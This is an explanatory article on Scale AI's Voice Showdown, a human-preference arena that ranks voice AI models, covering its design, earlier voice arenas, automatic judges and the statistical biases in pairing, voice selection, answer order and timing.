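# Voice Showdown: Scale AI's preference arena for voice models

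## What Scale AI released in March 2026

Voice Showdown is a public ranking of AI models that people speak to. Scale AI, an American company best known for preparing training data for other firms' models, released it on 20 March 2026. People talking to a model on ChatLab, Scale's chat application, occasionally get two anonymous answers to the same spoken prompt and pick the one they prefer. Their votes feed two leaderboards: Dictate, for spoken prompts that the models answer in text, and speech-to-speech (S2S), for spoken prompts that they answer aloud.

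The technical report *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 models and 52 "model-voice pairs" at launch, with users speaking more than 60 languages. Models that talk usually offer several voices, and each pair is a model combined with one of its voices. If all 52 pairs belong to the six models that answer aloud, those models average between eight and nine voices each. The leaderboards rank models, so a vote for any of a model's voices counts towards that model's score.

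Eight models appear in Dictate and six in S2S. Three appear in both, which is how eight and six come to 11.

| Model | Developer | Dictate | S2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | yes | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | Google | no | yes |
| Gemma 3n | Google | yes | no |
| GPT-4o Audio | OpenAI | yes | yes |
| GPT Realtime | OpenAI | yes | yes |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | OpenAI | no | yes |
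| Qwen 3 Omni | Alibaba | yes | yes |
| Grok Voice | xAI | no | yes |
| Voxtral Small | Mistral | yes | no |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Microsoft | yes | no |

Google and OpenAI account for seven of the 11, and OpenAI alone for half of the S2S list. The Gemini models on the two lists are different. Google's Dictate entries include two from the Gemini 3 generation, while its one S2S entry is from the older 2.5 generation. Only GPT-4o Audio, GPT Realtime and Qwen 3 Omni are on both lists, so they are the only models whose spoken and written answers can be compared.

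Scale updates the rankings daily, and the launch figures show them as of 18 March 2026. Newer voice models have appeared since. By October, for example, SpaceXSI had Grok Voice 3.0, which Riley (2026) covered in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...* for the technology site SiliconANGLE.

### What a voice model does

A voice model takes in speech and produces an answer, in writing or aloud. There are two common ways to build one.

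The older approach is a cascaded system, a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, an ordinary text model answers the transcript, and, if the product talks, a speech synthesiser reads the answer out. The builder can use the strongest available text model and test each program separately, for instance by counting how many words the recogniser gets wrong. The weak point is the transcript. If the recogniser mishears a name, the text model answers a question about the wrong name. The transcript also loses tone of voice, so a sarcastic "great" looks like plain praise.

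An audio-native model takes audio directly, with no separate transcription step, so in principle it can use tone, hesitation or accent. But testers have no intermediate transcript to inspect. When an answer is poor, it is harder to tell whether the model misheard the question or understood it and answered badly.

Voice Showdown is an arena for audio-native models in which voters judge the whole answer. Its focus is similar to that of *AudioMultiChallenge*, a separate Scale Labs benchmark for spoken dialogue over several turns, which Scale contrasts with tests built around speech recognition or speech synthesis. *AudioMultiChallenge* can test both audio-native models that reply only in text and those that also produce speech.

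That choice probably explains why some prominent models are missing. Gosai and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were among the very few leading reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer) to accept audio through their API, the interface other software uses to call a model. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude did not. Anthropic has no entry on either list, and OpenAI's entries are its dedicated audio models, not its flagship at the time.

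The distinction between the two designs has blurred since the launch. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, a voice model for ChatGPT, passes users' queries to the company's best text models, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). A voter who preferred such a system's answer might be responding to the voice model, the text model behind it, or both.

Despite its name, Dictate mode has the model answer the user's speech in text, as a chatbot would answer a typed question, rather than transcribe it. Dictate is closer to an ordinary text ranking than S2S is, since only the input changes. In S2S, the model has to process speech, answer and speak, and it can lose a vote on any of the three.

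Both modes test turn-based conversation, in which the user and the model each wait for the other to finish. In full-duplex conversation, as on a telephone call, both sides can speak and listen at once, so people interrupt, talk over each other, or murmur agreement while the other carries on. Once the user interrupts one of two models being compared, there is no longer a common prompt on which to compare them. Gosai and colleagues accept that full-duplex conversation needs something other than paired comparisons, and plan a full-duplex mode with a different ranking method.

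### What an arena is

Suppose a man is planning a dinner with GPT Realtime, which he chose in ChatLab. He has run out of eggs and asks, with a fan running behind him, what he can use in a cake instead. This time Scale's system also sends the question to a second model. He hears two answers, each in a voice that is new to him. One suggests mashed banana and gives the quantity in a single sentence. The other lists four substitutes and contains a question about the kind of cake. He then chooses which response he prefers, and his options are the left one, the right one, both or neither. In Dictate, he would have read two texts side by side instead.

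The comparison is blind because he does not know which model gave which answer. Neither answer is wrong, so a test with an answer key could not have ranked one above the other. His vote records a preference, and people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

An arena collects many such votes and turns them into a ranking. A single vote is very little evidence about two models, but thousands of votes spread over many pairings make it possible to estimate how strong each model is, even against models it has rarely been compared with. Chess ratings do the same for players. Scale's launch announcement, *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026), gives the number of comparisons behind its findings only as "thousands".

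*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or continually new, and whether they are scored by correct answers or human preference. MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, has fixed questions and correct answers. A weekly programming contest also has correct answers, but its questions are new each week. MT-Bench has fixed questions and scores the replies by an approximation of human preference. An arena uses new questions and actual human preferences, so developers cannot train a model on the questions in advance, and nobody can rerun the arena exactly because next month's users will ask different things.

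### From Chatbot Arena to a voice ranking

Voice Showdown's format is based on Chatbot Arena, which Chiang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023. Visitors to that site type any question, get answers from two anonymous text models and vote for the better one. If they can't decide, they can keep chatting with both models before voting, declare a tie or rate both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The site later took the name LMArena. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, calls it "the go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems".

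Scale's first public rankings, the SEAL Leaderboards, belong in the opposite corner of that scheme. They are named after the company's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the first four tested whether models could write code, handle Spanish, follow detailed instructions and solve fifth-grade maths problems. Scale AI kept the test sets private so that nobody could use them to inflate a score.

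On 22 September 2025, the company added SEAL Showdown, which ranks text models by users' votes. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) justified the new ranking by arguing that the popular public leaderboards rely heavily on hobbyists and combine all their votes into one score without knowing who the voters are. Scale could verify its contributors' country, age, education, profession and language, so it could publish separate rankings for separate groups. In the early data, Gemini matched ChatGPT and Claude among users over 50, but not among younger users.

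SEAL Showdown also differs from Chatbot Arena in when people vote. On Chatbot Arena, people come to a website and put a question to two models that the system has picked. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes that take place during a user's conversation with a model of their own choosing. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which the user can decline before seeing any answers. One answer comes from the model already in use (the in-flow model) and the other from an opponent. Both models get the conversation so far as context. After the vote, the application reveals the models' names and continues the chat from the winning answer.

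This difference affects what the votes mean. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may be there to try out models and may ask questions designed to trip them up, while SEAL Showdown voters are mostly working on their own tasks and want a usable reply. However, a reply late in a conversation depends on everything before it, including earlier replies from one of the two models being compared, which could give one of them an advantage. Scale adjusts its scores for any such advantage.

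The first SEAL Showdown table had 13 entries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They covered ten models, because three versions of Claude each appeared twice, with and without extended thinking. GPT-5 Chat came first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

Voice Showdown followed six months later. Gosai and colleagues describe its method as largely an extension of the text version, and it keeps the main parts: the comparison inside an ongoing chat, the in-flow model and its opponent, and the statistics that turn votes into scores. Most of what is new in the method deals with problems specific to speech. For example, a regular user may recognise a model by its voice, and the test would then no longer be blind when they vote.

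### A referee, not a contestant

Scale built its business on labelling data for AI developers and is now turning towards selling AI systems to large organisations. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, sees the choice of a chief executive with a background in enterprise sales as confirmation of this shift. Scale's clients include Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Defense and Meta, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Meta also owns 49% of the company in non-voting shares.

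Voice Showdown ranks other companies' voice models. It is not a voice assistant, and Scale entered no model of its own. JBizNews' *Scale AI Launches ‘Voice Showdown’ To Rival OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic*, a repost of a story from the financial news site Benzinga, wrongly describes it as a product meant to compete with those three companies. OpenAI and xAI made four of the six models on the S2S list, and Anthropic had no model in the contest.

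Scale has a commercial interest in the companies whose models it ranks, though more as their supplier than as their competitor. Scale AI (2026) advertises speech recordings for training voice models on the same page as its Voice Showdown announcement. Its frontier data team refines models for laboratories including OpenAI and Google, and the company cut dozens of jobs on that team in December 2026, Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

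Voice Showdown's closest rival is probably LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) described the text version as a rival to LMArena when it launched. VentureBeat, covering the voice launch, called Chatbot Arena the text benchmark that Voice Showdown most closely resembles.

Scale presented the release as a first, but its wording varies. Gosai and colleagues call it "the first global preference arena for voice AI" in their summary and an industry first for audio-native models in their introduction. Gu and colleagues call it the first preference arena for voice models, without "global". They also claim that no earlier voice benchmark was based entirely on real human speech from users around the world. The claims differ in scope, so an earlier arena for programs that only read text aloud, for example, might count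 against the claim about "voice AI" but not the one about audio-native models.

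## Earlier voice arenas and the case for human votes

Scale uses human votes, though they are slow to collect, because it considers ordinary tests inadequate for voice models. In the launch announcement, Gu and colleagues argue that most voice benchmarks use no real human speech and that very few are multilingual. They also call voice quality inherently subjective, since it depends on whether the model understood the speaker, gave a good answer and sounded natural.

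The case for human votes rests mostly on subjectivity. By Scale's count, 81% of the arena's prompts are conversational or open-ended (40% chitchat, 33% open questions and 8% brainstorming). Gu and colleagues write of the open-ended prompts, "You can't score that with automated metrics." Each type of technical task makes up less than 3% of prompts.

The 81% may overstate the share of prompts with no right answer, because "open question" usually means a question asked without an accompanying text, and many of those, such as "Who wrote *Emma*?", have a right answer. The complaint about synthetic speech also needs qualifying. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own test of spoken dialogue with ten earlier speech benchmarks, and lists seven of the ten as using human recordings, one as synthetic and two as mixed. But many such recordings are of people reading aloud or acting.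 Recordings of people asking an assistant for something they wanted were scarce.

The argument is also incomplete, because a program might predict which answer people would prefer even where no answer is correct. Researchers had started studying whether programs can do this a year before Voice Showdown.

### Talk Arena

The best early evidence for Scale's position came from Talk Arena, a university project. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held et al., February 2025) describes it as a site where people spoke a request and compared two anonymous text answers, which is close to what Scale later called Dictate.

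The researchers recruited 484 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. All had used chatbots before. The site gave them no example tasks and only instructed them to ask for whatever they would expect of a voice assistant. They then picked an answer or said they had no preference. The site displayed the text character by character because models send text in chunks of different sizes, which could reveal which model had written it.

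Six systems make 15 possible pairings. Fifty participants judged each pairing and cast ten votes each, for a total of 7,500 votes. Five of the systems were audio-native: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Typhoon and DiVA. The sixth was a cascade in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the request and Llama 3 8B, a small text model from Meta, answered it.

The cascade came first in the vote, followed by DiVA, which was trained to imitate a text model. GPT-4o ranked below both, although it did best on existing speech benchmarks.

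The requests help explain this. Li and colleagues listened to 100 of them and classed half as questions about knowledge, 17% as requests for advice, 16% as chat and 10% as tasks to carry out. One person asked what to consider before buying brine shrimp. A transcript of that question loses almost nothing, so an audio-native model could gain little from hearing the speaker's tone. The answers were also text, which gave an advantage to systems that wrote well.

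Voters could also explain their choices, by typing or speaking. In a sample of 100 explanations, the most common reasons were:

| Reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | 31% |
| Helpfulness, including whether the model answered at all | 24% |
| Answering in the right language | 12% |
| Accuracy | 11% |
| Human-likeness | 11% |

Human-likeness could help or hurt a model. One voter liked a model for being "friendly and inquisitive", while another preferred "the AI that admits it cannot have opinions". Accuracy is surprisingly low on the list, given that half the requests were knowledge questions. Voters may care about accuracy but be unable to judge it, since people often don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

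The ranking is now out of date, since all six systems date from 2024 or earlier. The test covered only single questions from people living in the United States. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that it was unfair to some models. GPT-4o was the only one tuned for spoken replies, and Typhoon and Qwen2-Audio sometimes answered in Thai or Chinese.

Li and colleagues' comparison with existing tests has more lasting value. They ran the models on 20 speech datasets, which covered skills such as transcription, recognising emotion and sarcasm, identifying accents and answering spoken questions, and checked whether any of them ranked the models as the voters had. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. No dataset scored above 0.33. For six systems, a tau of 0.33 means that the two rankings match on the order of ten of the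 15 pairs.

Combining the tests did not predict preferences much better. After the researchers removed datasets that overlapped too heavily, the rest together explained 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two had a significant positive link with the votes. One was a set of spoken questions that a model could answer from a transcript alone. The other was a test of guessing the speaker's age, which is unlikely to have measured a skill that voters valued, because every model did worse than chance on it.

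For text models, by contrast, Li and colleagues note that popular benchmarks such as MMLU correlate with Chatbot Arena's results at above 0.8. Six systems are too few to estimate any correlation precisely, but the gap between text and speech is large. The speech tests of the time predicted people's choices poorly, though a better test may be possible.

### Can a program predict the vote?

But William Held and Diyi Yang, who both worked on Talk Arena, also co-wrote two 2026 papers in which automatic scores come much closer to human preferences.

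One approach is to have an audio model do the judging. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) played models two spoken answers and asked which was better. The answers came from 13 systems responding to 82 spoken instructions that depend on delivery, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper. In the best set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair three times, once for the words, once for the expression and once for the sound quality, and the majority decided. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 when the same model judged each pair only once.

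The human ranking was based on little data. Four annotators, all colleagues or collaborators of the researchers, made 508 judgements, an average of about 6.5 for each of the 78 possible pairings.

The automatic judges also had biases. Manakul and colleagues tested four models on pairs of answers that people had rated as equal, and all four tended to choose the longer one. Order mattered too. When GPT-4o Audio had to say which of two clips was faster, it chose the second clip 49% of the time even after the researchers had swapped them. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) audited newer speech judges and found order effects of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points in one of them.

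People, like automatic judges, tend to prefer longer answers. In the *MTalk-Bench* study, people chose the longer of two spoken answers 56.5% of the time, and three automatic judges did so between 52% and 59% of the time. Voice Showdown's voters also prefer longer answers, so a program that predicts their votes well will reproduce some of their biases.

The other approach uses ordinary benchmarks but weights their questions differently. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected 776 ratings from native English speakers in the United States. Each person talked to one of seven models for up to ten minutes and rated the experience on a six-point scale, rather than choosing between two models. The researchers then ran the models on 40 tasks from five benchmarks, with about 16,000 questions. The average score on the full set had a correlation of 0.85 with people's satisfaction.

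That figure is not comparable with Talk Arena's much lower 0.33. Gan and colleagues averaged 40 tasks instead of taking each one separately, tested different models, and used Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order. One of their seven models also scored far below the others on both measures, which makes a high correlation more likely.

They then fitted a regression that weighted each question to predict satisfaction. With 100 well-chosen questions, the correlation rose to 0.98. This figure is inflated because, in each round, the researchers fitted the weights to six models and then calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six used for fitting.

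Gan and colleagues acknowledge this and report a stricter test. They fitted the weights to five models, then predicted which of the other two models people had preferred. The regression was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the same 100 questions without fitted weights. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the improvement amounts to about one more pair in the right order. The 0.85 is therefore solid enough to take seriously, but the increase from 0.85 to 0.98 is much less solid.

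The satisfaction results in this study also give a more recent comparison of cascades and audio-native models. GPT-4o's audio-native version came first. A cascade built around GPT-4o mini came third, well ahead of the audio-native version of GPT-4o mini. So cascades no longer led, but audio-native models didn't always beat them.

### Ranking models and judging single answers

A program can rank models well and still be a poor judge of any one pair of answers. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 70% of comparisons, and a program agrees with the human choice 65% of the time, whichever model the person chose. The program will then pick A in 56% of comparisons:

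0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

This program is not much use for judging a single pair of answers. Over a thousand pairs, though, A will almost certainly finish ahead, as it should, because averaging removes the random part of the program's errors. A bias towards one of the models remains after averaging. If B gives longer answers and the program scores longer answers higher, B may finish first, and more data will make the wrong result look more certain.

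Averaging ratings can make the correlation between them much stronger. In the data that Gan and colleagues collected, ratings for naturalness and overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.63 across the 776 individual conversations. When the same ratings were averaged for each of the seven models, the correlation was 0.97.

*AudioJudge* reports a similar contrast. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o Audio ranked systems by the content of their spoken answers, and its ranking closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.93. With the same kind of prompt, it identified the faster of two clips only 55% of the time, compared with 78% for people and 50% for random guessing.

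Judging single pairs remains difficult, especially when they differ in delivery. *REAL* (2026), published in November, trained a model to judge how lifelike speech sounds. The model matched the human choice on 84% of standard pairs but only 65% of pairs chosen for finer differences in delivery. Qwen3.5-Omni, a general-purpose model, did slightly better on the latter, at about 68%.

We shouldn't expect any judge to agree with people 100% of the time, because people disagree with each other. In *S2S-Arena, Evaluating Speech2Speech Protocols on Instruction Following with Paralinguistic Information*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two people judge the same spoken answers in a tenth of their comparisons. The two agreed 83.7% of the time.

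Du and colleagues found that automatic judges agreed with people when one model was clearly better, but that agreement dropped sharply when two models were close. For non-verbal sounds, agreement was near zero in some cases when the judges worked from audio, but often above 0.85 when they received a transcript with notes such as "laughs".

Scale's statement that automated metrics can't score open-ended conversation is therefore too strong. Automated metrics can probably sort good voice models from bad ones at a fraction of the cost of human votes. They are much less dependable for choosing between two good models, which is necessary for ranking the top of a leaderboard, and researchers still need human judgements to test new metrics. These studies also don't show that automatic scores would match the votes of people speaking 60 languages. The satisfaction ratings came from native English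 speakers in one country, and the instructions in the 13-system test were synthetic speech.

### The claim to be first

Talk Arena also casts doubt on Scale's claim to have built the first preference arena for voice models, as do two academic projects from 2025 in which people listened to spoken answers.

S2S-Arena appeared in March 2025. Jiang and colleagues wrote or selected 154 spoken prompts, 94 synthetic and 60 recorded by humans. The prompts covered 21 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and reciting a tongue twister at three speeds. In the first version, 22 native Mandarin speakers with good English made about 400 comparisons, and GPT-4o's realtime model ranked first. A later version reports 1,001 comparisons among ten models.

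*MTalk-Bench* used longer dialogues. Its researchers wrote scripts with a language model's help and paid native English speakers to record them. For some prompts, they altered the recordings to sound like children or elderly people. They kept 1,602 of 1,912 comparisons after quality checks. They also included answers by human speakers, which ranked behind those of four of the ten models.

Arenas for synthetic voices test programs that read out a text and don't have to understand a speaker or think of a reply. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena*, visitors hear two voices read material on topics such as customer service and vote for the one they prefer. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* applied paired comparisons to synthetic voices in ten Indian languages, using more than 5,000 fixed sentences. Such arenas date back to at least March 2025, when Jiang and colleagues mentioned one called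 TTS-Arena.

| Arena | Who voted | Whose prompts | What voters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk Arena | 484 paid participants in the US | Their own, spoken | Text |
| S2S-Arena, first version | 22 native Mandarin speakers | The researchers', mostly synthetic speech | Speech |
| *MTalk-Bench* | Recruited annotators | The researchers' scripts, recorded by paid speakers | Speech |
| *Speech Arena* | Visitors to the site | Set by the site | Synthetic voices |
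| Voice Showdown | ChatLab users | Their own, spoken | Text or speech, depending on the mode |

VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* attributed the "first global" claim to Scale without endorsing it. Without the word "global", the claim would be wrong, because people had already been voting on voice models for more than a year. It would still be wrong if limited to audio-native models, since five of Talk Arena's six systems were audio-native. Gosai and colleagues' "industry-first" claim could still be true if it means the first such arena run by a company.

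The claim about real human speech also depends on the word "global", because Talk Arena's prompts were all real speech but its participants all lived in one country. More narrowly, Voice Showdown is the only one of these arenas where people in many countries vote on spoken answers to their own spoken prompts during conversations they were already having.

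## How one comparison runs, from spoken prompt to vote

The man who has run out of eggs has asked several questions while planning dinner, and so far only GPT Realtime has answered him. Voice Showdown shows comparisons on fewer than 5% of voice prompts on average, so someone who speaks to ChatLab 40 times in a week can expect fewer than two comparisons.

The system also never offers a comparison for speech shorter than five seconds, and it filters out greetings and acknowledgements such as "okay" and "thanks". If he asks only "What can I use instead of eggs?", which takes about three seconds, he would not get a comparison. If he adds that his guest can't stand bananas and that the cake has to be in the oven in ten minutes, the longer question might trigger one.

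These filters remove prompts that most models would answer similarly, but they also remove some hard ones. Language mismatch, where a model answers in a different language from the user's, is most common on prompts under about eight seconds, because the model has little speech to work with. A model that often mishears very short questions probably does slightly better in Voice Showdown than it would if every prompt counted.

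### Choosing the opponent

Scale can pick only one of the two models, because the user has already chosen the other. Without any adjustment, popular models would get most of the votes. Janie Gu, Showdown's product manager, told VentureBeat that new users "go for the big names".

To counter this, Scale draws pairs of models with a formula that first appeared in the Chatbot Arena paper. Gosai and colleagues use the same strategy for voice as for text, and Scale AI gives the formula in its report on the text arena:

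P(a) ∝ √(Σ / N) − √(Σ / (N + 1))

P(a) is the chance of drawing a pair of models, N is the number of times the system has already drawn that pair, and Σ is the estimated variance of its win rate. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If we take Σ as the variance of a single vote, the first square root is the standard error of the win rate, or roughly how far off it is likely to be, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. A pair's chance of being drawn is therefore proportional to how much one more vote would reduce that error.

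Suppose an arena has three models, A, B and C. Without ties, the variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. It is 0.25 for a pair that splits evenly and 0.16 for a pair that splits 80 to 20. B and C have met ten times and won five each, so another vote would reduce the standard error by

√(0.25 / 10) − √(0.25 / 11) = 0.15811 − 0.15076 ≈ 0.0074

A and C have also met ten times, but A won eight, and the reduction is 0.0059. A and B have met 40 times and won 20 each, and the reduction is only 0.0010. Dividing each of the three reductions by their total gives chances of 52%, 41% and 7%.

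The system then has to find someone to judge the pair. Scale AI draws a pool of pairs and gives each one to a user who is already talking to one of the two models. Say that 80 of 100 active users are talking to A, 15 to B and 5 to C. The pair A–B can go to 95 of them, but B–C can go to only 20. If a pair's chance of finding a judge is proportional to the number of eligible users, the result looks like this:

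| Pair | Votes so far | Chance under the formula | Eligible users | Share of comparisons served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 5 to 5 | 52% | 20 | 20% |
| A–C | 8 to 2 | 41% | 85 | 68% |
| A–B | 20 to 20 | 7% | 95 | 12% |

The pair that most needed votes now gets a fifth of them instead of half. Scale AI acknowledges that the comparisons it serves do not follow the formula's probabilities. In the text arena, comparisons were still spread more evenly across models than popularity was, which heavily favoured GPT-4.1.

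A pair's win rate is less certain when it has few votes. More time would fix that, but it would not fix a second problem, which comes from the scoring method. The method gives each model a single strength and assumes that these strengths explain every win rate. When that assumption fails, frequently sampled pairs have more influence on the scores. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that two arenas could then sample the same people's preferences differently and publish different rankings, however many votes they collected.

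How often each pair is compared can change the ranking of the three models. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, but prefer C to A 60% of the time. No set of strengths can match all three results. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the best fit puts A first, B second and C last. With the shares in the table's last column, the same preferences put B first, C second and A last. Real preferences are probably less circular than this, but a much smaller distortion can reorder two models whose strengths are nearly equal.

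A standard correction is to divide each vote by the probability of drawing its pair. A vote on B–C would then count 3.4 times as much as a vote on A–C. Chiang and colleagues include this step in their method for Chatbot Arena, but the equations Scale has published for its text and voice arenas give every vote the same weight. Gosai and colleagues do not report how many votes each pair of voice models received, so it is hard to say how much the correction would change their ranking.

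The eligible users may also differ from everyone else, because only people who have chosen B or C compare the two. If B handles some accents poorly, many speakers with those accents may have already stopped using it, so few of the people judging it would have those accents.

### Hiding the familiar voice

In Dictate, the system only has to hide the models' names. In S2S, users could also recognize a model by its voice, and someone who has been listening to GPT Realtime for ten minutes would do so immediately. Gosai and colleagues therefore sample combinations of a model and a voice, and exclude the voice the user has been hearing. GPT Realtime still answers the user's question, but in another of its voices.

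Voice Showdown also matches the two voices by gender. People may prefer a feminine or a masculine voice regardless of what it says, and which one they hear depends on the sampling, not the prompt. A fixed list labels every voice as feminine or masculine, and both answers in a comparison must have the same label.

Together, these rules define the set of comparisons that the system may serve to a given user:

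C = { ((mᵢₙ, v₁), (m, v₂)) : v₁ ∈ V(mᵢₙ), v₁ ≠ vᵢₙ, m ≠ mᵢₙ, v₂ ∈ V(m), G(v₁) = G(v₂) }

Here mᵢₙ is the in-flow model and vᵢₙ is the voice the user has been hearing. V(m) is the list of voices model m offers, and G(v) is the gender label of voice v. The in-flow model answers in any of its voices except the current one, and the opponent is any other S2S model in any voice with the same gender label.

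Suppose a user is talking to an invented model called Alder, which has two feminine voices, Ann and Amy, and a masculine one, Abe. The user has been hearing Ann. The two other models are Birch, with the voices Bea and Bob, and Cedar, with Cleo, Carl and Cole. Without Ann, Alder has two voices left, and each could be paired with any of the five opposing voices, which makes ten possible comparisons. Gender matching cuts them to five, because Amy can only be paired with Bea or Cleo, and Abe with Bob, Carl or Cole.

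A model with only one voice could therefore never be the in-flow model in an S2S comparison, because the system excludes that voice and would have no other to use. If Alder had no Amy, everyone who chose Ann would hear only masculine voices in comparisons.

VentureBeat reports that one model, which Scale does not name, won 30 percentage points more often with its best voice than with its worst. Work on speech synthesis suggests such differences are common. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial text-to-speech systems with eight voices each. Listeners heard two systems speak the same reply to a customer and chose the agent they would rather talk to. The spread among one system's voices was about three-quarters as large as the spread between systems. With only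 one voice per system, such a test could not separate the system's quality from the voice's appeal.

The two answers in Voice Showdown also differ in their words, so the voice probably matters less than it did in that study. But a single vote still depends partly on which voices the system happened to pick. Rotating the voices hides the in-flow model and also reduces this problem, because the effect of the voices averages out over the many votes combined into each model's single score.

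Voices matched by gender can still differ in other ways, including accent, apparent age and pace. Girard and colleagues found that listeners tended to prefer faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses. When choosing whom to talk to, listeners also tended to prefer more variation in pitch. Scale has less reason to remove such differences in delivery, since S2S is partly meant to test how well models speak.

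Even with the voice swapped, a regular user might recognise GPT Realtime by how it opens an answer or how much it talks. Gosai and colleagues therefore tested whether the in-flow model wins more often than its strength alone would predict. The estimated advantage was about zero in S2S and 0.01 in Dictate, which would turn an even contest into roughly 50.2% against 49.8%. They conclude that users do not systematically favour their current model and that the voice swapping works.

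The first conclusion is reasonable. The second is less certain, because Dictate has no voices to hide and the current model's advantage there was also close to zero. Perhaps users would not have favoured their current model even in its usual voice. The average could also be zero because some users recognised their model and stuck with it while others were ready for a change.

### Timing, listening and order

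A model that answers sooner might win votes for its speed, so Scale holds back both answers until each model has produced its first token, the first small unit of its output. If GPT Realtime is ready after half a second and its opponent after two seconds, the user hears nothing for two seconds.

The text arena did not hold back the faster model. Instead, Scale AI adjusted the scores afterwards for the difference in loading time. Slower answers tended to do better. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but accepts that something else about the slower models could be responsible. The voice arena's waiting rule may therefore protect fast models from a bias towards slow ones, as well as the reverse.

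*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an arena inside a code editor, also waited for the slower model before showing programmers two suggestions for the next lines of their program. The longer programmers had to wait, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. The arena then chose slow pairs less often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. If voice users are similar, a comparison with a slow model will lose more of its voters, and those who remain will be the patient ones. Waiting for the slower model also hides differences in speed that matter on a live call.

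In S2S, answer A always plays first. The user must hear at least three seconds of each answer before voting, which is seven or eight words at an ordinary speaking pace. Every voter therefore hears both voices, but may vote before hearing the part of an answer that matters. A transcript appears beside each recording, so voters can read the rest, and some votes will depend on reading as well as listening.

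Paid studies can be stricter about checking that listeners are paying attention. In each session, Girard and colleagues included four attention checks in which one of the agents told the listener to choose it. An arena inside people's own conversations can hardly do that without disrupting them.

The user then votes for one answer or chooses a tie, either "both good" or "both bad". A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and either kind of tie as 0.5. S2S users also mark what was wrong with the losing answer, but those marks do not affect the scores.

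Because one answer always plays first, Gosai and colleagues estimate the effect of position along with the models' strengths. The coefficient in S2S is 0.05. For two equally strong models, the chance that the first answer wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.512

This is about 51% against 49%, or some 25 more wins for the first answer than the second in every thousand votes without ties. In Dictate, where both texts appear on screen together, the coefficient is −0.01, which is close to zero. The published scores correct for position in both modes.

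A listening study can cancel the order effect by playing every comparison in both orders to different listeners, as Girard and colleagues did. Scale cannot do this, because each prompt belongs to one person's conversation and that person hears the answers once. It relies instead on the statistical correction, which removes the average effect but would miss, for example, a stronger effect on long answers.

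Some automatic judges also favour the first answer. When Manakul and colleagues had four audio models compare the content of two spoken answers, three preferred whichever came first. GPT-4o Audio gave the same verdict on about 90% of pairs when the order was reversed. The bias among Voice Showdown's voters seems modest by comparison, though the two studies measured bias differently.

### After the vote

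Accounts differ on what happens after the vote. According to Scale AI, the application encourages the user in the text arena to switch to the winning model. The user can decline, and can change models at any time. After a tie, the conversation continues from the in-flow model's answer.

According to VentureBeat, a user who votes for GPT-4o Audio over Gemini in the voice arena is "now talking to GPT-4o Audio" for the rest of the conversation. Neither the technical report nor the announcement by Gu and colleagues mentions an automatic switch. Scale may have replaced the nudge with a switch for the voice arena, or VentureBeat may have overstated the nudge.

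VentureBeat argues that the switch discourages casual and dishonest voting because voters have to live with their choice. Careless votes can change a leaderboard. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and replaced some of them with random ones, to imitate visitors who don't care about the result. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose five places, one fell five places, and one did not move. Nobody knows how many votes on such sites are careless.

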